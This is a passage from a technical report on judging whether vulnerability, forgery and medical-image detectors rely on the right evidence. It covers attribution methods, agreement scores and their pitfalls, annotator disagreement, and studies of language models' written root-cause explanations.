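Other results suggest that some of the detectors responded to real signs of forgery. TruFor had an MCC of −0.40, but its AUC was 0.914 for separating subjects pasted onto real photographs from unforged images that had undergone similar processing. A gate based on the background mask would penalise it for marking the wrong side of an edit that it had detected. When an image generator had produced the new background, however, TruFor's AUC was only 0.587, and changing the mask would not make it useful for detecting those forgeries.

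A method that doesn't look for forgeries at all can also score well. Uluirmak and Kurban took the true outline of each subject and marked everything else. They measured the result with pixel F1, which applies precision and recall to pixels instead of whole images. On every full background replacement, the marked area matches the mask exactly, because the mask is *defined* as everything except the subject, so pixel F1 is 1. On local edits it is 0.080. Four of the five types of forgery in the main test set are full replacements, which would give an average of

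$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 0.080}{5} = 0.816$$

The reported figure is 0.821, probably because the test set contains slightly fewer local edits than forgeries of the other types.

This method marks the same area whether or not the photograph is forged. When Uluirmak and Kurban pooled the pixels from all the images and counted marks on unforged ones as false alarms, the method's F1 dropped to 0.621. After training on the benchmark, the detector Mesorch reached 0.940 on the pooled measure but only 0.436 on local edits. Evaluators testing whether a detector can locate a forgery should therefore look mainly at local edits, where finding the subject doesn't reveal the forged area.

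### How far experts disagree

The two reviewers for Risse and colleagues initially agreed on 82% of functions. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance, was 0.64:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.64$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and the reported figures imply a chance level of about 0.50. The raters judged only whether each function was the source of a vulnerability. They would probably agree less about which lines to mark.

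Radiologists can disagree about what they are looking at as well as where it is. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues, 2022), 36 radiologists looked at saliency maps for 20 lung CT cases and described the important areas. They agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of 41 areas (12%). This standard seems strict, since average agreement within the groups of cases was between 50% and 72%. But if one expert sees a nodule and another sees a blood vessel, they will also disagree about whether the detector was right to use that area.

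Small differences in position can also affect whether a box passes. Suppose two radiologists draw square boxes of the same size around a lesion, and one box is further right and further down, each by 10% of its width. Each box covers 81% of the other, but their intersection over union is 0.81/1.19, or 0.68. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 would reject either radiologist's box if the other's were the ground truth.

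Jiang and colleagues sorted cancers into four levels according to how closely the two radiologists' boxes matched. The saliency maps of two AI models matched the annotations best at the highest level of agreement and worst at the lowest. The models also detected more of the cancers that the radiologists agreed on. An evaluator who discards disputed cases to get cleaner marks will therefore tend to discard the cancers that the detector is most likely to miss.

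### Replies to the objection

Using several annotators catches individual mistakes and shows which cases are disputed. It also gives evaluators a more realistic target, which is for a detector to agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. However, that target is most lenient on the hardest cases, where the experts agree least. Using several annotators also multiplies the cost and can't correct an error they all share, such as overlooking a valid but unexpected feature.

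An evaluator could also accept more than one region or give partial credit. For `xmlStrncat`, the evaluator could accept line 23, 26 or 31, calculate agreement with each, and keep the highest score. This scores the detector more fairly, but it also makes chance matches more common. In a 20-line function, a detector that highlights one line at random will match a single accepted line 5% of the time and one of three accepted lines 15% of the time. The evaluator would need to report the score for random highlighting alongside the detector's.

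Annotators can also answer "unknown". The reviewers for Risse and colleagues used a "No decision" label when neither could settle a case within 15 minutes, which happened for only 3 of the 300 functions. However, they could look at the fix and any public vulnerability report. Annotators given only the function, as most detectors are, would have had to answer "unknown" for all 151 vulnerable ones, leaving nothing to score. If annotators use the wider context, the gate tests the detector against evidence it never received.

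Evaluators could instead mark the regions a detector must not rely on. Security engineers who disagree about the cause of an overflow can probably agree that a comment is irrelevant, and radiologists can agree that a text marker at the edge of an X-ray is not a sign of disease. Evaluators can also mark harmless inputs this way, which can help explain false alarms.

BG-REAL applies this idea to image processing. It pairs each type of forgery with unforged images that went through similar processing without a change of content. Uluirmak and Kurban used these controls to test B-Free, a detector of AI-generated images. It flagged 35% of untouched photographs, but 94% of photographs whose backgrounds had passed through an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that compresses and reconstructs a picture. Its AUC for distinguishing local edits from these controls was 0.113, so it usually gave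 the unforged image the higher score. They found this without having to decide which part of a forged image B-Free should have used.

This only works for irrelevant features that somebody has thought of, and even careful controls can introduce new ones. In the first release of the benchmark, Uluirmak and Kurban stored the original photographs losslessly but saved all the controls and most of the forgeries as JPEGs. A classifier that used only file properties flagged every control and 30% of the originals. Much of what had looked like sensitivity to processing came from the difference in file format. A detector can also avoid every forbidden feature and still misuse the permitted ones, for example by flagging every `strcpy` whether or not the code checks the length first.

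## Computing an explanation and scoring its agreement

After marking the regions, an evaluator must compute attributions for the detector and score how well they match those regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for part of an input to be absent, and that a saliency map is only meaningful relative to them. The scoring formulas also rest on assumptions. Changing either set of assumptions can change an agreement score substantially, even if the detector stays the same.

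### Integrated gradients

The most obvious attribution is the gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes when one input value changes slightly. It fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with a single input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only input gets no credit. The same problem can occur when a detector is already certain that an app is malware.

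Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which represents the absence of evidence, to the real input $x$. If $F$ is the model's output, the attribution for input value $i$ is

$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is exactly how much the output changed. The same holds for any number of inputs, a property known as completeness:

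$$\sum_i r_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Software approximates the integral from the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. The method needs those gradients, so it suits neural networks but not decision trees. Code tokens have no intermediate values, so Pintore and colleagues apply the method to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, with a baseline such as a row of padding tokens.

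The baseline matters because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. Black is a common baseline for images, and it gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on that pixel. In a dataset of white digits on black, the missing strokes that distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8 would get no attribution. Air also looks dark on an X-ray, so the same problem could affect a model that detects a collapsed lung by the air around it. An evaluator can use a blurred image as the baseline instead, or average over many training images, but each choice gives different attributions. They all satisfy completeness, so that property can't show which one is right.

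### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image to produce grids of features. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th grid in the last convolutional layer, with $h$ rows and $w$ columns. The method first averages the gradient of the output over each grid, which gives the grid a weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=1}^{w}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

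It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

$$H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

A cell of $H$ has a large value where features that raise the output are strong. Software then enlarges $H$ to the size of the image. Grad-CAM needs no baseline and only one backward pass through the network, so running it on a whole test set takes little compute.

The maps are coarse, however. In the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, a 320-pixel-wide X-ray becomes a grid of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the map marked only the cell containing a 16-by-16-pixel nodule, the intersection over union would be 256/1,024, or 0.25, even though the network had found the nodule.

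Grad-CAM also needs a grid of features. Chapagai and colleagues adapted it to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, by treating the patches as the grid. Its scores correlated poorly with those from LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP agreed with each other moderately well (0.51 to 0.62). The researchers treated LIME and SHAP as the reference methods for that model. Requiring Grad-CAM for every detector would therefore mean testing some of them with an unsuitable tool.

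### Other methods, and what each one needs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$, then a common version of the rule is

$$r_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,r_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

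The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron with a relevance of 1 and incoming contributions of 3 and 1 would pass back about 0.75 and 0.25. Pintore and colleagues used AttnLRP, a variant with additional rules for transformers.

Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two networks can give identical outputs on every input and still receive different LRP attributions, because LRP also depends on how a network is built. Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid this problem, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). If a deployment gate used LRP, a developer could in principle rebuild a detector to raise its agreement score without changing any of its decisions.

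Attention weights are already inside any transformer. In each layer, several "heads" calculate how much every token draws on every other token. If $A_{h,j,i}$ is how much token $j$ draws on token $i$ in head $h$, then the relevance of token $i$ is

$$r_i = \sum_h \sum_j A_{h,j,i}$$

The sum has to be over the attention each token receives. The attention a token gives always adds up to 1 in each head, so summing that would produce the same score for every token. Attention is never negative, so when Pintore and colleagues add up the token scores in each line, longer lines tend to score higher.

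The remaining methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion hides one part at a time and records how far the output falls. LIME hides random combinations of parts, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses the model's weights as the attributions. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the parts to a baseline one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over the possible orders. There are too many orders to try them all, so software usually tries a sample.

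| Method | What it needs from the model | Typical cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and a grid of features | One backward pass |
| LRP | Every layer's weights and activations, with a rule for each type of layer | One backward pass |
| Attention weights | A transformer's attention values | One forward pass |
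| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per hidden part |
| LIME | Outputs only | Often hundreds of runs or more |
| SHAP | Outputs only, or gradients in some faster versions | Depends on the number of samples |

An outside evaluator who can only send inputs to a vendor's detector and read the results can use only explanation methods that rely on outputs. These methods can be slow. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered images for each LIME explanation, and they ran LIME and SHAP on at most 500 X-rays per site to save time.

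Two well-founded methods can also give different explanations of a very simple model. Suppose the output is the smaller of two input values, the values are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first value, because raising the second would change nothing. SHAP averages over both orders of adding the values and gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. But if an annotator had marked only the first value, integrated gradients would put all of its weight inside the marked region and SHAP only half.

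### Six ways to score a map

Suppose an input has $n$ parts, such as pixels or lines of code. Let $r_i$ be the relevance of part $i$ after any rescaling, and let $M$ be the set of $m$ parts in the ground-truth region.

The pointing game checks only the part with the highest $r_i$, scoring 1 if that part is in $M$ and 0 otherwise. The average score over many inputs is the hit rate.

Intersection over union (IoU) needs a cut-off. If $S$ is the set of parts whose relevance passes the cut-off, then

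$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|S \cup M|}$$

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that this favours maps that cover the whole object, when a classifier may need only part of it. They worked with computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and questions about them, such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of, so they knew which pixels mattered. They proposed two scores that need no cut-off. Relevance mass is the share of all relevance that falls inside the region:

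$$\text{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}$$

Relevance rank takes the $m$ most relevant parts, $T_m$, and calculates how many of them are in the region:

$$\text{Rank} = \frac{|T_m \cap M|}{m}$$

Pintore and colleagues use a soft version of IoU, also known as the soft Jaccard score, which they call Detection Alignment. It lets a line belong partly to the set of highlighted lines. With $g_i = 1$ for marked lines and 0 for the rest,

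$$\text{Soft Jaccard} = \frac{\sum_i \min(r_i, g_i)}{\sum_i \max(r_i, g_i)}$$

Area-normalised enrichment, which Chapagai and colleagues used for the chest area, divides relevance mass by the share of the input that the region covers:

$$E = \frac{\text{Mass}}{m/n}$$

The score equals 1 when a map spreads its relevance evenly. It corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest, which would otherwise change the score even if the model behaved the same way.

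### Two functions, each with one vulnerable line

Take a ten-line function in which the vulnerable line has a relevance of 1.0, two neighbouring lines have 0.5 each, and the other seven have 0.1. Then take a fifty-line function in which the vulnerable line again has 1.0 and each of the other 49 lines has 0.1. The soft Jaccard scores are

$$\frac{1.0}{1.0 + 2(0.5) + 7(0.1)} = \frac{1.0}{2.7} = 0.37 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.0}{1.0 + 49(0.1)} = \frac{1.0}{5.9} = 0.17$$

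The other formulas give very different pictures of the same two maps:

| Score | Ten lines | Fifty lines |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance rank | 1 | 1 |
| IoU, keeping lines at 0.5 or above | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Relevance mass | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Soft Jaccard | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Enrichment | 3.7 | 8.5 |

The vulnerable line stands out more clearly in the longer function, where no other line has more than a tenth of its weight. But the longer function's soft Jaccard score is less than half the shorter function's, because the small weights on 49 harmless lines add up.

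Relevance mass and soft Jaccard are equal here only because the single marked line has a relevance of exactly 1. In `path_name`, the C function that CodeBERT flagged mainly because of the wrong lines, the marked line had a relevance of 0.354 and the other lines' relevances added up to 7.39. Its soft Jaccard score was 0.042 (0.354/8.39), and its relevance mass would be 0.046 (0.354/7.75).

### What a map with no information would score

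A map that gives every line a relevance of 1.0 does not indicate where the vulnerability is. Its soft Jaccard score is 1/10 = 0.10 in the ten-line function and 1/50 = 0.02 in the fifty-line one. A threshold of 0.2 would pass the first worked example, which scores 3.7 times as high as the uniform map, and fail the second, which scores 8.5 times as high. If the rule-maker set one threshold for the mean score, the result would depend partly on the length of the functions in the test set.

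The function `path_name` has at least 19 lines, so a uniform map would score no more than about 0.05. The attributions scored 0.04, which is roughly the same as no localisation. That is a poor result for a detector, but it isn't evidence that the model avoided the vulnerable line.

An explanation can score high more easily when the ground-truth region is large. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a smile-detection model, all with an accuracy of 92% to 93%, and scored their explanation maps against several parts of the face. The map's peak fell on the skin in more than 99% of images for all three copies, but on the mouth in 84%, 0.2% and 39%. An evaluator who used the skin as the ground-truth region would have found no meaningful difference between a model whose map usually peaked on the mouth and one whose map almost never did.

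Enrichment corrects for region size, but it has a ceiling of $n/m$. A perfect map scores 10 in the ten-line function and 50 in the fifty-line one, while a region covering 60% of an X-ray can never score above 1.67. Another option is to correct relevance mass in the way that Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between annotators:

$$\frac{\text{Mass} - m/n}{1 - m/n}$$

With the kappa-style score, a uniform map scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1, whatever the size of the region. In the worked examples, the shorter function scores 0.30 and the longer one 0.15, so the shorter one is ahead again, although enrichment put the longer one well ahead. Enrichment measures how many times better than uniform the map is, while the kappa-style score measures how much of the possible improvement over uniform it achieved. Both corrections are reasonable, so a rule-maker has to decide which of these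 matters.

A uniform map is also an easy baseline to beat. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre of a photograph does well at the pointing game, because people tend to centre their subjects. The equivalent for code might be a rule that always highlights the longest line, or every line that calls a copying function. If a detector's attributions can't beat such a rule, its agreement score may reflect where vulnerabilities usually are rather than anything the detector learned about the particular function.

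Comparing detectors on the same functions and regions avoids some of these problems. The pointing game and IoU gave nearly the same ranking of the 195 image classifiers that Bang and colleagues scored, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Baniecki and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between relevance mass and relevance rank on chest X-rays. The choice of formula therefore seems to matter less when comparing two detectors than when deciding whether one passes an absolute threshold.

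### Other choices that move the score

Explanation methods produce numbers on different scales, so evaluators usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. They can divide every value by the largest, or use min-max scaling, which first subtracts the smallest value so that the least relevant line becomes 0. In both worked examples the largest value is already 1.0, so dividing by it changes nothing. Min-max scaling, however, turns every 0.1 into 0. This raises the soft Jaccard score from 0.37 to 0.53 in the ten-line function, and from 0.17, which would fail almost any threshold, to a perfect 1.00 in the fifty-line one.

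Negative attributions also affect the score. Integrated gradients and LRP can give a negative value to a line that lowered the classifier's output, as a length check might. Suppose the vulnerable line in a ten-line function has a value of 1.0, a length check has −1.0 and the other eight lines have 0. If the evaluator sets negative values to zero, as Baniecki and colleagues do, soft Jaccard is 1.00. If the evaluator takes absolute values, it is 0.50. If the evaluator applies only min-max scaling, the eight irrelevant lines become 0.5 each and the score is 0.20. It also matters whether negative values are handled before or after token values are summed into line values, because positive and negative tokens can cancel out in the sum. The effect may be small in practice; Pintore and colleagues got very similar results with absolute values.

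In colour images, each pixel has separate attributions for red, green and blue, which must also be combined. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best one for each method and score. They also tried five noise levels, four sample sizes and four variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Such a search is fair in a study of what explanation methods can achieve, since every method gets the same treatment. But a developer seeking approval for a classifier could try all 800 combinations and submit the highest score, so the rule has to fix these settings before anyone runs the test.

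The choice of cut-off affects IoU just as much. Bang and colleagues kept pixels more than one standard deviation above the mean for Vanilla Gradients, and used a cut-off of 0.5 for Grad-CAM. On the ten-line function, the standard-deviation rule keeps only the vulnerable line and gives an IoU of 1.00, while a cut-off that includes lines at 0.5 gives 0.33. Part of the gap between the two methods' scores on image classifiers could therefore come from the cut-offs. If a fixed number of lines is kept instead, the result depends on the function's length. Taking the ten highest-ranked lines, as Ganz and colleagues did to guide their fuzzer, would always include the vulnerable line of a ten-line function, and would include that of a fifty-line function 20% of the time by chance.

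The detectors that Pintore and colleagues tested read at most 510 tokens of code, and 426 of the roughly one thousand vulnerable functions were longer. If the vulnerable line comes after that limit, it can't receive any attribution. An evaluator who drops these functions measures how well the detector uses the code it reads. Keeping them better reflects how the detector will handle real code, but the score then combines the effects of the length limit and of reliance on the wrong lines. Reporting the truncated functions separately would show how much of a low score comes from each.

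Evaluators also have to decide how to score harmful inputs that the detector misses. Scoring them as zero, as Pintore and colleagues do, can hide a large difference in agreement. A detector with 90% recall and an average agreement of 0.30 on the functions it flags would score 0.27. One with 50% recall and an average agreement of 0.50 would score 0.25, although its attributions fall on the right lines much more often when it flags a function.

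An evaluator can leave out inputs the detector missed or score the maps it produces for them anyway. Chapagai and colleagues tried both with X-rays from a second hospital. Limiting the test to diseases the model had flagged raised the pointing-game hit rate of their convolutional network from 0.54 to 0.69 but lowered that of their transformer from 0.37 to 0.15. With a threshold of 0.3, the transformer would pass only if missed diseases were included.

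## Scores measured on vulnerability, malware and forgery detectors

Vulnerability detectors are the easiest of the three to score, because security fixes provide marked lines with little extra work. Pintore and colleagues trained three code models (CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small) on each of three datasets (BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul), producing nine detectors. They tested all nine on BigVul, where they could extract the vulnerable lines, and used the soft Jaccard score to measure agreement between the explanations and those lines.

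| Training data | Model | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
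| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The ninth detector, LineVul trained on PrimeVul, had an F1 below 0.01, so they left it out.

LineVul and CodeT5 reached F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93 after training on BigVul, but their agreement scores were only 0.08 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct flags were based on non-vulnerable lines, which can't be seen from F1 alone. Comparing LineVul with CodeBERT, the model it builds on, offers some support for this. Both were trained on the same data, and LineVul's F1 was more than twice as high, but their first-layer agreement scores were almost the same, so the higher F1 didn't come with more attention to the marked lines.

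The Devign rows need a different reading. Only 1,005 of the 18,864 test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have a precision of 0.053, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.053 \times 1}{0.053 + 1} = 0.10$$

The three detectors trained on Devign scored 0.10 to 0.13. One of them, CodeBERT, produced the map of the function `path_name` that highlighted `memcpy` rather than the vulnerable `strcpy`. It flagged the function correctly, but so would a detector that flagged everything. CodeBERT may still have used `memcpy` as a shortcut, but it hardly worked on BigVul, so the example doesn't show an accurate detector relying on the wrong lines.

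### Do harmless lines drive the output?

Several things could lower an agreement score even if a detector used the right lines. One is the rule that missed functions score zero. The paper doesn't report recall, but F1 limits how low it can be. Precision can't exceed 1, so

$$\text{recall} \geq \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

LineVul trained on BigVul has a recall of at least 0.83, so leaving out the vulnerable functions it missed would raise its best agreement score from 0.12 to at most about 0.15.

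Truncation could matter more. The detectors read only the start of 426 of the 1,055 functions used for scoring. A very generous assumption is that all 426 scored zero because their vulnerable lines came after the cut-off, and that LineVul's misses were all among the other functions. The 43% of functions that were neither truncated nor missed would then average 0.28. The true figure is probably much lower, since many long functions must have a vulnerable line near the start.

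Neither correction shows whether 0.12 is a bad score, because the paper gives no chance baseline and even a good map can score low on a long function. An average of 0.12 could come from maps that usually peak on the right line or from maps that almost never do. Reporting the hit rate, meaning how often the peak falls on the right line, would have distinguished these cases with very little extra work.

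The marks are also unreliable, since most of the BigVul functions that Risse and colleagues reviewed weren't the source of a vulnerability. A detector shouldn't lose points for ignoring a harmless line that is marked in one of those functions.

Comparing detectors on the same functions avoids some of these difficulties, since the same marks and lengths apply to each. With integrated gradients, CodeT5 scored 0.078 after training on BigVul and 0.138 after training on Devign. The functions that the BigVul detector missed can't explain the gap, because leaving them out would raise its score to 0.09 at most. So the BigVul detector, which was accurate, gave the marked lines less weight than the Devign detector, which did no better than flagging everything. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for its conclusion, but the result depends on the attribution method. With last-layer attention,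 the BigVul detector scored higher (0.112, compared with 0.092 for the Devign detector).

Pintore and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about −0.61 between F1 and agreement, but it was not statistically significant, and they rightly draw no conclusion from it. Recalculating it from the eight detectors in the table gives −0.31 and +0.45 for the two attention measures, −0.55 for AttnLRP and −0.45 for integrated gradients, so even the sign is uncertain. The near-zero scores for CodeBERT trained on PrimeVul are suspicious. An F1 of 0.17 requires a recall of at least 9%, so the average first-layer score on flagged functions would be below 0.0005, far lower than an uninformative map should score.

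An intervention test would show more directly whether these detectors rely on the wrong code. The researchers could have changed the vulnerable line in each flagged function and counted how often the flag disappeared, then done the same with the most heavily weighted harmless line. Without that test, their results make such reliance plausible and give a buyer good reason to ask for the test.

### Ten explanation methods against a random baseline

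An earlier study, *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), did include a baseline. It applied ten explanation methods to seven detectors built on older neural networks. Four of the detectors read code as a graph and three read it as a sequence of tokens. The researchers used BigVul and SARD, a collection of test programs with known weaknesses, and scored only the vulnerable code each detector had flagged.

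The line that triggers a vulnerability can differ from the lines that a fix changes. In one SARD example, a program copies 99 characters from an array that has room for 50. The fix enlarges the array and leaves the copying line, which triggers the error, unchanged. That line appears in both the vulnerable and the safe version, so it is of little use to a detector trained to separate them. Someone who marks only triggering lines may be expecting a detector to highlight code that doesn't help it tell the two versions apart.

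The paper's abstract refers to the precision of the highlighted lines, but the score is closer to recall. If $S$ is the set of highlighted tokens and $M$ the set of tokens in the marked lines, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|M|}$$

Seven highlighted tokens often can't cover a whole line, so Cheng and colleagues also calculated the highest coverage possible. These are the results for the lines changed by a fix, using the best of five explanation methods for each detector:

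| Detector | Dataset | Random tokens | Best method | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM | SARD | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| SySeVR | SARD | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| VulDeePecker | SARD | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| TokenLSTM | BigVul | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| SySeVR | BigVul | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| VulDeePecker | BigVul | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The best explanations got only about 8% to 16% of the way from the random score to the highest possible score. A coverage of 0.09 is nearly twice the random score and almost a third of the maximum, but it would look very poor without those two scores for comparison.

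The graph-based detectors gave much more varied results. One method, GNN-LRP, covered 82% of the fixing lines for the IVDetect detector on SARD, but on BigVul all five graph-based methods did worse than random for two of the four detectors. A threshold based on the average would not show this difference.

Low coverage alone could mean that the explanations were wrong about the detectors, so Cheng and colleagues also changed the highlighted tokens and measured how far the detector's output fell. For SySeVR on SARD, changing the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the predicted probability of a vulnerability by 0.86, compared with 0.13 for seven random tokens. LIME's tokens covered only 21% of the tokens in the fixing lines, against 15% for random ones. SySeVR therefore depended on LIME's tokens, but they left out most of the code that a fix would change. Some were in triggering lines,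 though coverage there was also less than half of the maximum.

Another of their measures is less convincing. They made 100 small random changes to each input and examined those that flipped the output from vulnerable to safe. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of those changes touched neither a triggering nor a fixing line. But most tokens in a function lie outside the marked lines, so most random changes would miss them anyway. Interpreting these percentages requires comparing them with the share of all changes that missed those lines.

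The training data also affected where the attributions fell. The researchers retrained some detectors on pairs of functions that differed almost only in the fixing lines, which should make shortcuts less useful for separating the classes. For the detector Reveal, Grad-CAM's coverage of those lines rose from 40% to 68%, but PGExplainer's fell from 65% to 50%.

Cheng and colleagues also took 100 correctly flagged samples for each of six types of weakness and repaired them by hand in ways that SARD doesn't use, for example by copying fewer characters instead of enlarging the array. The seven detectors classified only 10% to 32% of the repaired samples as safe. IVDetect did best, but it still flagged 68% of them, even though its explanations had covered 82% of the fixing lines. It had probably learned what a typical SARD fix looks like without learning what makes the code safe, and a detector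 can get a high agreement score either way.

DeepWuKong, which recognised the fewest repairs, also responded to arbitrary variable numbers introduced during data preparation. Software had replaced variable names with numbered ones such as VAR1 and VAR2, and the same variable could have different numbers in the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. When the researchers changed the numbering in one pair, DeepWuKong misclassified both functions.

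### Comparing written root causes

Large language models can write a reason for each verdict, and an evaluator can compare it with an expert's account of the root cause. This is roughly an agreement test, but it uses a different kind of evidence from attributions. A formula calculates an attribution from a model's gradients, internal values or responses to changed inputs, whereas a written reason is more output from the same model and may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

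Written rationales can, however, express things that a heatmap can't. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) describes a Python function that checks a user's permission before publishing a draft. It checks whether the user can publish in general, but not whether they can publish that particular draft. If annotators marked the line with the check and a saliency map highlighted it, the map would score well whether the model had noticed the gap or merely reacted to the word "permission". A reader could tell from a written rationale which explanation the model gave.

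Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, gave ten language models 114 real vulnerabilities and their 114 patched versions, along with related code from the same projects. Each model had to state a verdict and a root cause. GPT-5 wrote the reference root causes using the fixes, bug reports and developers' discussions. Two researchers worked out 100 of them independently and agreed with GPT-5 every time, and human reviewers settled the other 14. GPT-5 also judged whether each model's answer matched the reference.

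Of the correct verdicts, 30.3% came with a wrong root cause. In a separate example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but gave a call to `sprintf` as the cause. It described the faulty `strncpy` call as "good practice", so a developer who followed its advice would have left the real bug in place.

The 30.3% figure comes from models that gave 2,394 correct verdicts out of 4,560, or 52.5%, on a set where half of the functions were vulnerable. Random guessing would do nearly as well. Many of the correct verdicts must have been lucky, so it's hardly surprising that the reasons given for them were often wrong.

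The 30.3% figure probably understates the problem for detected vulnerabilities. The correct verdicts include patched functions that a model labeled safe, where there was no root cause to misidentify. Llama-3.1-8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but found the right root cause in fewer than 10% of them, so fewer than one in eight of its correct flags had the right explanation.

Errors by the GPT-5 judge don't change the result much. The researchers checked 400 of its judgements by hand and found that it was wrong in about 9% of the cases it called mismatches and 1.5% of those it called matches. If the same error rates applied to the correct verdicts, the share with mismatched explanations would fall from 30.3% to about 29%.

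The researchers also tested whether irrelevant changes to code affected the models' reasoning. They renamed variables and inserted dead code in 100 small artificial programs, leaving the lines responsible for the vulnerability unchanged. They scored the models with a version of F1 that counts a detection only if the root cause is right. Scores fell by an average of 26.7 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69% to 23%. When the models were told which type of weakness to look for, the average drop was 14.5 points. Even a correct explanation on an ordinary test may therefore depend on features that an attacker can easily change.

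Sun and Meng calculated the error rate only for vulnerable functions that a model had flagged, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 30.3%. Their test set contained 100 vulnerable Python functions and their patched versions. They first gave three language models only the function, then ran the models as part of DREA, in which each model directs a smaller one to search the rest of the project for evidence. GPT-4.1 compared each rationale with the public vulnerability report and the fix.

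| Model | Code available | Correct flags (of 100) | With the right reason | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole project | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | Whole project | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | Function | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | Whole project | 53 | 36 | 32% |

With access to the whole project, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 80 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.2 found 53, but each gave the right reason for 36. DeepSeek-V3.2 also flagged 45% of the patched functions, compared with 28% for GPT-5.2. A buyer who judged them by recall would choose DeepSeek-V3.2, while one who needed explanations developers could act on would probably choose GPT-5.2. This is a practical argument for measuring reasons as well as verdicts, and it holds whether or not those reasons faithfully describe how the model works.

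The test is strict because it counted a rationale as flawed if it described a plausible but different bug, even though that rationale might have led a developer to a real problem. The judge seems fairly reliable, since it agreed with one security researcher on 96% of 50 cases and with another on 94%. When the models' reasoning failed, they often gave a generic complaint about insufficient input validation, whatever the real vulnerability was.

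These results may not apply to newer tools. In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues also tried Claude Code and Codex, which can search a project themselves. Claude Code scored 78% on the stricter F1, and Codex scored 81%.

### What can be measured for malware

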